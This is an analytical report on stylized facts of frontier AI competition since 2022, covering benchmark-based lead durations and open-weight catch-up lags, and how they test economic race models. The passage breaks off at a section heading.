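# Stylized facts of frontier AI competition since 2022 and the race models they test

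## What a stylized fact is and how it can test a race model

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a small number of companies have competed to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Economists and AI-safety researchers often describe this competition as a race, and some of them have built race models, which are mathematical models in which rival developers choose speed, effort or safety while competing to lead in a technology. People already draw policy conclusions from these models. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses one to conclude that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the companies down. How much to trust such a conclusion depends partly on whether the model fits the competition so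 far.

A stylized fact is a simplified statement of a regularity that recurs in data and that a credible model of the subject should reproduce, so stylized facts are one way to check a race model. *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences* (Hirschman, 2016) gives examples from outside economics, including "Democracies rarely go to war with each other."

### Kaldor's facts

The economist Nicholas Kaldor coined the term "stylized fact" because he was unhappy with how his colleagues built theories of growth. In *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*, Kaldor (1961) complained that they tended to assume away technical progress and uncertainty, then blame those two factors when the results did not match the record. He wanted theorists to start from the facts. Since statistics always come with qualifications, he thought a theorist should feel free to "concentrate on broad tendencies, ignoring individual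 detail" (quoted in Skidelsky 2017, *Stylised Facts*), and then look for a hypothesis that would explain those tendencies.

Kaldor listed six regularities. As *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) restates them, output per worker and capital per worker grow at rates that show no trend, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and capital's share of national income stay roughly level. An early test on American data for 1900 to 1953, recounted by Smith (2019), found significant trends in most of the ratios economists had taken to be constant. Economists kept using the list anyway, although *The New Kaldor Facts* (Romer and Jones, 2010) proposed a new one built around ideas, institutions, population and human capital.

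Hirschman defines stylized facts as simple empirical regularities in need of explanation. Under this definition, researchers who call a pattern a stylized fact are claiming that it deserves explanation ahead of other patterns, without making any claim about its causes.

### Using a pattern to reject a model

Growth theory also has an example of a fact that discredited a family of models. Around 1990, Paul Romer and others explained growth as the result of research, in which people look for innovations that raise productivity. In simplified form, their models contain the equation A′/A = δL, where A is the stock of knowledge, A′ is the yearly addition to it, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers should therefore permanently double the growth rate.

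*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) tested the prediction of some growth models that more researchers would raise productivity growth. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen more than fivefold since 1950, from under 200,000 to almost a million, but productivity growth showed no lasting increase. A defender of the models could argue that some other force had cancelled the effect, but that force would have had to offset an exponential rise for decades, and Jones rejected the models.

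The fact that counted against these models was imprecise. Jones's 95 percent interval for the change in average American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. It was still precise enough to test the models, because they predicted a fivefold increase from growth of about 2 percent a year, which is far outside that interval.

Jones then revised the equation to A′ = δLAᵠ, with φ below 1, so that the yearly flow of new knowledge rises less than proportionally with the existing stock. Long-run growth in the revised model equals n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate, and growth no longer accelerates as the number of researchers rises. Research subsidies, which raised growth permanently in the original models, raise it only temporarily in the revised one. Fitting the model to the fact changed the policy advice, which is the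 main reason to test race models the same way.

Ecologists do something similar called pattern-oriented modelling, which *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla et al., 2005) describes. Modellers run a simulation and use each observed pattern as a filter, rejecting parameter values or accounts of a process that do not reproduce it. Even a weak filter can help. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* (Grimm, Johnston et al., 2020) compares the method to meeting a stranger at an airport, whom you could recognise from a photograph, but also from knowing that he is a man with glasses and a red suitcase.

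Testing a model against several patterns together suits frontier AI, where each available pattern is weak evidence. But the test is stronger only to the extent that the patterns are independent. If followers catch up quickly, leads will tend to be short as well, so matching both patterns is less than twice as much evidence for a model as matching one.

### A race with no finish yet

Race models have four parts in common: players, choices, a prize and a risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the players are teams trying to build the first true AI. Each team chooses how many safety precautions to take, and precautions lower its score. The team with the highest score wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reduced the race to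 pairs of people who repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development.

In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing capacity between customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. The model represents risk as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent.

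Nobody can yet test such models by collecting finished races and recording who won, by how much, and whether disaster followed. Researchers can try this with patent races, because those end. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model ends when somebody builds the first true AI, an extremely powerful machine, and the race in Gan's model ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Neither has happened, so there are no outcomes to record. Gan takes the central numbers, an 18-month race and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the result an illustrative scenario.

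A race model usually implies something about the outcome and also about the race in progress, such as how far apart the rivals are, how many of them stay in and how much care they take. People can already observe the race in progress, so regularities in it can count against a model long before anybody wins.

### Terms

In this literature, "model" can mean a race model, which is a set of equations about competitors, or an AI model, which is a trained program such as the one behind ChatGPT.

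The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available AI model has reached at a given date. This definition leaves out unreleased models, which is a limitation because a lab may be further ahead in private than in public. A frontier lab is a developer whose best model is at the frontier or within a stated number of months of it. The number has to be stated because it determines which developers count as frontier labs.

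Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so some researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index. The most important one for measuring leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), built by the research organisation Epoch AI.

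Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. It comes from chips, data centres and electricity, and a lab that uses compute for one purpose cannot use it for another. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or a partner's.

### Five candidates

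The period runs from ChatGPT's release to December 2026, about four years. Five regularities look like candidates for stylized facts of frontier AI competition in that time:

1. Leads are short, in that the top model usually stays ahead of its nearest rival for months rather than years.
2. Catch-up is fast: after the first model reaches a given capability level, followers, including makers of open-weight models, get there with a short lag.
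3. A small and fairly stable group of firms produces the models at the frontier.
4. Frontier labs devote a modest share of their resources to safety work.
5. Most frontier labs have voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, published policies that specify which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

The list has these five facts because race models are about leads, rivals and precautions. It could have included others, such as falling prices and the growth of compute. Skidelsky considers the objection that theory always determines which facts are picked, and replies on Kaldor's behalf that stylized facts come more from historical reflection and observation than from abstract theory. The objection has more force for AI races because the theory came before most of the history. Armstrong and colleagues published nine years before ChatGPT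 was released. Choosing the topics in advance does little harm as long as the data can still contradict the models.

### Rules for admitting a fact

A stylized fact can rest on faulty analysis, as an example from economics shows. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that average growth falls sharply in countries whose public debt exceeds about 90 percent of national income. Politicians who wanted spending cuts cited the result. According to Hirschman, other scholars had trouble reproducing it, partly because the paper did not make clear how it weighted different countries. Then Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained the spreadsheet. He and two of his advisers found a calculation error and a weighting scheme that counted one year of high debt in one country as much as seventeen years in another. When they corrected both, the sharp drop disappeared.

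A candidate stylized fact should have a stated definition. "Labs spend little on safety" can be true of compute and false of published papers, and nobody can check the claim without knowing the denominator. A candidate should also rest on more than one source, preferably sources that measure in different ways, because two groups that use the same benchmark scores can make the same mistake.

Persistence over several model generations is harder to judge. A pattern seen only in 2023 might just reflect the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. Kaldor's facts described decades and Jones had a century of growth data, so four years is very little by their standards. But AI developers have replaced their leading models many times since 2022, and each replacement is another test of whether a pattern holds.

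Finally, a stylized fact must give a range of values that a model could miss. "Leads are short" excludes no model. If the evidence instead put typical leads between one month and one year, a model in which the leader stays three years ahead would be wrong, and its author could not defend it by arguing about what "short" means.

### Four verdicts

A race model fails on a fact when no plausible parameter setting brings its output into the observed range. It passes when its output falls inside that range without modellers having built the result in. This last condition matters a lot because modellers put many things into race models by hand.

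Gan's model matches some stylized facts because Gan built them in. It has three labs, consistent with the small group of frontier firms, and they devote 5 percent of their compute to safety, consistent with the modest safety share, but Gan assumed both numbers. The labs also put half their compute into capability research because Gan adjusted one parameter, the sensitivity of the contest to arriving early, until they did. Built-in matches like these provide no evidence for the model. Jones's repaired growth equation is a milder case. He set φ below 1 because growth had stayed flat, so flat growth cannot count as evidence for the equation.

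Fitting a model to an imposed target can rule out some versions of the model, but it cannot confirm the versions that survive. For example, Gan finds that if the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of the contest parameter makes the labs choose the 50 percent share.

The fourth verdict, silent, applies when a model has no variable to compare with the fact. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once and there is no calendar time, so nothing in the model corresponds to a lag in months. Silence is not necessarily a fault. Grimm et al. (2020) distinguish models for demonstration, understanding and prediction, and a demonstration only needs to show what follows from its assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* is a demonstration in this sense, and its silence becomes a problem when someone uses it to forecast what today's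 labs will do.

### What a pass leaves open

Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, a study of field voles, gives the standard ecological example: small mammal populations rise and fall in cycles, but researchers usually cannot tell from the cycles alone what drives them. Short leads in AI pose the same problem. Rivals might copy one another's methods, buy the same new chips at about the same time, or work harder whenever they fall behind. A model built on any of these mechanisms could reproduce the short leads, and a government trying to slow the race would want to know which model was right.

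The ambiguity can also arise within a single model. Gan points out that the 50 percent research share identifies only the product of the prize's size and the contest's sensitivity to timing. Labs that respond strongly to a small prize and labs that respond weakly to a large one would therefore look identical.

Regularities can also break, which Skidelsky thinks is the better criticism of Kaldor's method. Someone committed to a set of stylized facts may be slow to notice a change in trend, and policies inspired by those facts may have caused the change. Economists call the general point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. Hirschman describes stylized facts as "generalizations about moving targets". Of the five candidates, the voluntary adoption of safety frameworks looks the most vulnerable to such a change. The September 2026 accord already acknowledges that governments may later write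 its safety controls into law. If a law came to require safety frameworks as well, every lab might go on publishing one, but a model of why labs do so voluntarily would no longer apply.

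## Benchmark records: how long a lead at the top lasts

The first candidate fact is that leads at the frontier are short. Most of the evidence comes from one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so its strength depends on how Epoch builds the scale and how much error it contains.

### How the index merges benchmarks

Developers rarely test two models on the same set of benchmarks. Epoch gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

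expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.21 and 0.08). A model at 150 on the index should score 72 percent on ARC-AGI and 59 percent on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 well but barely separates models near 170, which would all score close to 100 percent.

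Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only benchmark scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. The method comes from research in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind, one of the labs that the index ranks, funded that paper, but Epoch has full rights over the index.

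Each score has a 90 percent credible interval, meaning that if Epoch's statistical model is right, there is a 90 percent chance that the AI model's capability lies inside it. The interval accounts for noisy and missing scores, but not for the possibility that the benchmarks measure the wrong things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch fixes their scores, and every other interval is relative to those two scores. Intervals tend to be wider for scores further from them. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, has one 6.4 points wide.

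### From points to months

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculated from data it accessed on 1 September 2026 that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. One point therefore corresponds to about 26 days at the recent pace and about two months at the older one. Epoch AI had earlier dated the speed-up to April 2024, so converting points to time is less certain for mid-2024.

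Converting a gap this way gives the time the frontier would need, at its average speed, to gain that many points. It is not a forecast of when the rival will catch up, which could be much sooner or later.

### Seventeen models, nine changes of lab

In July 2026 Epoch AI published a study of how long each record-holder had led. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. Epoch counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

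The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead having "changed hands 17 times". Epoch was counting changes in the top model, though the wording suggests that one company overtook another each time. For example, OpenAI kept the lead in October 2025 when GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the record-holder.

The competitors in race models are labs, so the count by lab is more useful. Epoch's September data contains the release date, score and developer of each record-holder. Its separate lists of reasoning and non-reasoning records have to be merged, because several models on the non-reasoning list after September 2024 scored lower than reasoning models already on sale. The merged list also has 17 record-holders after GPT-4. OpenAI overtook its own model in eight of the 17 cases, and a different lab took the lead in the other nine. The table shows those nine changes, GPT-4's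 original lead, and two later changes from the autumn of 2026.

| Lab | Took the record with | Date | Days until another lab took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
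| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | about 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | early September 2026 | about 67 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | roughly tied within days |

(The March 2025 date follows from Epoch's figure of 98 days for o1. The September data puts Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later.)

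Labs hold the record longer than individual models do. After GPT-4's lead ended, the median completed lead by a lab was 78 days, and the longest was 216 days. OpenAI held the record for 662 of the 831 days between GPT-4 losing it and the release of Fable 5, or about 80 percent. Anthropic and Google each overtook OpenAI twice, and each time OpenAI regained the record within three months.

The last three rows bring the record up to December 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Epoch scored it at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. Later that month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models, both at about 174.

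GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's index rose from 166 to 169 in two months, although the model had not changed. Epoch refits the whole index as new benchmarks and scores come in, which changes old scores. Three points is about two and a half months of progress, so only gaps between scores from the same refit are meaningful.

### A worked example: April to June 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026. It scores 161.71 in Epoch's September data. The best public model from any other lab on that day was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, at 155.93. At a rate of 14 points a year, the 5.78-point gap is a lead of about five months.

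The intervals run from 158.95 to 164.88 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 154.11 to 157.74 for Opus 4.7. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. At the low end of the gap, GPT-5.5 Pro could be 2.76 points below its central score and Opus 4.7 could be 1.81 points above its own, for a combined error of 3.3 points. At the high end, the combined error is 3.7 points. The gap is then between 2.5 and 9.4 points, and the lead between two and eight months. The errors are not fully independent, because both scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty. Shared errors partly cancel, so the true range is probably narrower.

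Even the low end of that range is a real lead. The five-month lead in points lasted only 47 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.48.

The same arithmetic gives Fable 5 a lead of 0.77 points over GPT-5.5 Pro, or about three weeks. Given the error bars, Fable 5 could have been from roughly three months behind to four months ahead, and the chance that it was the better model is only about 60 percent.

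### Which changes survive the error bars

Epoch's July data had the order reversed, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Fable 5 at 161.00. The July study listed GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader, so its 17 models cannot be exactly the same 17 as in the September data. With the July scores, the OpenAI lead that began in December 2025 would still have been ongoing when the study came out.

The apparent leader also depends on how Epoch dates and groups model versions. Its earlier data had a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3, which would have put Google in front for the whole summer of 2024. The September data splits the model into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, which removes Google's summer lead.

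Epoch counts any increase in the central score as a change at the top, and says that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several stays "moderately". A strict version of that test requires a new leader's whole interval to lie above the old leader's. In the September data, only six models after GPT-4 pass: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Five of them have since lost the lead, after holding it for 96 to 120 days, about twice the seven-week median.

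The strict test has a bigger effect on the count by lab. Only two changes of lab remain, Google passing OpenAI in November 2025 and OpenAI passing Google in March 2026. Before November 2025, no lab was clearly ahead of OpenAI, though OpenAI was not necessarily clearly ahead the whole time. The strict count is also fragile, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have added two more changes but missed by 0.06 of a point. Non-overlap is a stricter standard than a significance test on the gap itself, so the strict count is best read as a lower bound on how often the lead changed.

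### Other rankings disagree about the leader

When GPT-6 Astra took the ECI record, it did not take the lead on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 61 there, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Fable 5.1. In November Fable 5.2 led that index with 65, as O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reported. Anthropic was therefore in front on the Intelligence Index in both September and November, while on the ECI the lead passed to OpenAI in between. (Fable 5.2's 65 is below the 66 implied for its predecessor, which suggests that the Intelligence Index itself changed between those dates.)

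Leads also depend on the type of task. Epoch publishes versions of the ECI for particular fields, which keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimate models' capabilities from the relevant benchmarks alone. In September GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 more to build a cybersecurity version (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). A lab could therefore build a long lead in hacking that barely shows up in the general index.

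The same split appears on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. A record also doesn't show whether a model can do real work well. In Hong's tests on real work at Epoch, neither of the two models that topped the ECI met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

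Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compares countries instead of labs. According to Caixin Global's summary, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the Index found that American and Chinese models have traded first place on a leaderboard since early 2025. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by 2.7 percent, or about 40 points on a rating of 1,503. That lead can't be converted into months, because it is a percentage of a leaderboard rating and the summary gives no yearly rate of improvement. It is consistent with small margins at the top, but the changes of leader fit less well with the ECI, where no Chinese model has ever held the record.

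### Models the public cannot see

The frontier, as defined here, covers only publicly available models, so it omits the better models that labs have not yet released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partner organisations had already been using it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The public got a model of the same class only in June, with Fable 5, according to the newsletter *AI #172*. Mythos Preview has no score in Epoch's July data.

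This probably explains the worked example. When GPT-5.5 Pro opened its five-month lead over Anthropic's best public model, Anthropic already had a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in use. If the index had scored Mythos Preview at about Fable 5's level, Anthropic would have reached the front, or come close to it, in April, and OpenAI's 180 days at the front would have looked more like four or five months.

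Private models distort the comparison only when labs delay release by different amounts. Suppose lab A reaches a given capability internally at time a and releases after a delay p, while lab B reaches it at time b and releases after a delay q. A's public lead is (b + q) − (a + p), which equals its internal lead, b − a, plus the difference in delays, q − p. The two leads are equal if both labs wait two months, but if A waits two months and B releases immediately, a two-month internal lead for A becomes a public lead of zero.

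Nobody outside the labs knows these delays well, and they may be growing. OpenAI stated in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had helped solve long-standing mathematical problems before its release, and first gave it to a limited set of organisations. Governments can also affect the delays. The newsletter *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported that Anthropic closed Fable and Mythos after the US intervened in June 2026. While they were closed, the public could not use the model with the highest score.

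Labs measure their private models, but outsiders cannot add the results to the public series. Anthropic's version of the ECI includes many internal benchmarks, and according to reference notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The public lead is the right comparison for race models in which labs react to a rival's visible progress. In models where the first lab to build some final system wins the prize, the internal lead matters more, and public data can give only rough bounds on it.

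### Was GPT-4's year an exception?

The Decoder suggests that GPT-4's lead lasted so long either because the model was an outlier when it came out or because competition has become much fiercer since. It is hard to tell which from one case, but the size of the gap offers some evidence. Anthropic had the closest rival scores in Epoch's data for the summer of 2023, with Claude Instant about 5 points behind GPT-4 in August. OpenAI has since had leads at least that large. Its o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best rival in December 2024, and GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 ahead in April 2026. Rivals closed those gaps in 14 weeks and seven weeks, respectively.

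GPT-4's margin in points was ordinary, as far as the sparse early data can show, but rivals took unusually long to close it. Later leads were shorter partly because progress was faster. At 14 points a year instead of 6, a 352-day lead would last about 150 days, still twice the later median for labs. The rest of the difference could come from more rivals, better-funded rivals, or more frequent releases.

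The length of leads shows no sign of a gradual decline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Anthropic again took the record within four months of GPT-4 losing it, and individual models have since held it for between about three and 14 weeks, with no obvious trend. Epoch cannot reliably score models from before 2023, but based on provisional estimates it thinks it unlikely that any of them had a long lead either. GPT-4's year at the top therefore looks more like an exception than the last of a series of long leads. A model of the race from its beginning should still be able to produce one long lead, because the only one in the record came at the start.

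### The range

A race model should meet three conditions to pass on this fact:

- The leading lab typically keeps the top position for between one and six months. The observed median is two and a half.
- Stays of a year or more are rare. One of the 11 completed stays by a lab since March 2023 came close to that length.
- The leader's margin over the next lab is usually between zero and eight months of progress. The largest central estimate since 2024 is a little over six.

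The first condition is the least secure, because the strict test removes most changes in which lab leads. A model should therefore pass if one lab is usually in front and rivals a few months behind sometimes overtake it. A model fails if the first lab to get ahead keeps pulling away, or if the typical lead is measured in years.

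## Release dates and replications: how fast followers catch up

Three American labs have traded the lead, and other developers trail them. The best-documented followers publish open-weight models, and most of the leading ones are Chinese, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. A follower's lag is the time from when any model first reaches a capability level to when the follower's model does. Published estimates of the usual lag range from about two months to about ten, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers calculate it.

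### Looking back from a release

The simplest way to measure a follower's lag is to count the days since a leading model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which stays comparable over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

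A lag like this grows by one day each day until a better follower arrives, then drops. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, the lag would have climbed to about 195 days by early November, averaging about 145 days over that stretch, before falling to 64.

Raschka's other release lags are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These lags are measured at release, when each model is closest to the frontier, so measuring how far behind open-weight models usually are requires a daily average.

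Neither a look-back lag nor a gap converted from points to months forecasts how long followers will take to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index, and nobody knows yet how long an open-weight model will take to reach the current record of 368, set by Claude Fable 5.2.

### Jumps and trend lines

The frontier moves in jumps, which makes the lag ambiguous. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI in Epoch AI's data from May 2026. That is higher than the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was released 256 days earlier. But the best American models stayed near 150 until Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, was released 153 days before Kimi K2.6. The lag is therefore five months under the look-back rule, but measuring from GPT-5 would make it more than eight.

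A trend line smooths out the jumps in the leaders' scores. If the line is straight, a follower's lag in years is its distance below the line in points divided by the line's yearly gain, the same conversion as for leads. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026, or about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch's look-back calculation gave a shorter lag of four months, partly because of the jumps and partly because Epoch counts near misses as matches.

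The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, estimates the lag using trend lines. It runs developers' models on tasks under the same conditions and scores them with a simpler version of the ECI's formula, in which every task has the same slope. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models and put the Chinese frontier about eight months behind the American one. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds.

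### The main series

Epoch AI has published the longest series on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Its October 2025 estimate averages the delay over every score that both groups had reached. Epoch counted a follower as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counts as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

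For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch averaged over days instead, from 1 January to 28 May. It re-estimated all the scores many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This rule, which is lenient toward followers, gave a lag of four months. The lag rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's.

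Epoch AI measured the lag of Chinese models on each day from 2023 to December 2025, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, came at the start of the period, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. The shortest was four months.

The other estimates concern cybersecurity, where governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a given hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the same model on general and cyber abilities, and Epoch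 AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cyber estimate from October 2026 for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Source | Followers | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | General | 3.5 months on average (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, early 2026 | General | 4 months on average, 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
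| Raschka | Leading open-weight models on release day | General | Roughly 2 to 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

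These estimates measure the lag of whichever follower is best at the time. Any single company's lag is longer, because the best follower keeps changing. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro had replaced it by April 2026, and GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June, before Kimi K3 arrived in July.

### Why one model gets several lags

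Kimi K3 got very different assessments within weeks of its launch. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes on pairs of answers. American policymakers had been relying on estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six, and thought its benchmark scores overstated its ability. Raschka's 95 days, a little over three months, is shorter than thezvi's minimum.

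Such disagreements arise partly from the choice of index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the Progress Index when Meta released it in July 2024. But on the ECI, Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

A bigger reason that estimates of the lag differ is that developers could have seen the questions on some tests but not others. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, and included some that are not public. On one of these, PortBench, models rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a public set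 of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90 and 91 percent.

GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months, but CAISI found it clearly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

An independent analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

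Epoch AI considers it plausible that followers train on the test questions, or at least tune their models to well-known tests, and thinks its own estimates of the lag may be too short as a result. Part of the difference could also arise because scores on old public benchmarks bunch up near the maximum, as the GPQA scores do, which hides real differences between models. The way evaluators run the models can instead make followers look weaker than they are. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underrate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

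### Is the lag growing?

Epoch's average lag rose from 3.5 months to four, but Epoch changed its method in between, and four months is well inside the earlier interval. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking ability shrank. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, and by mid-2026 the lag was four to seven months. It warned that this trend is little help in predicting whether followers will match the sudden jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI's general estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

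The evidence doesn't show the lag steadily growing or shrinking. But even a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability, because frontier progress has sped up. Four months of progress added 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before reasoning models, and adds almost 5 now.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

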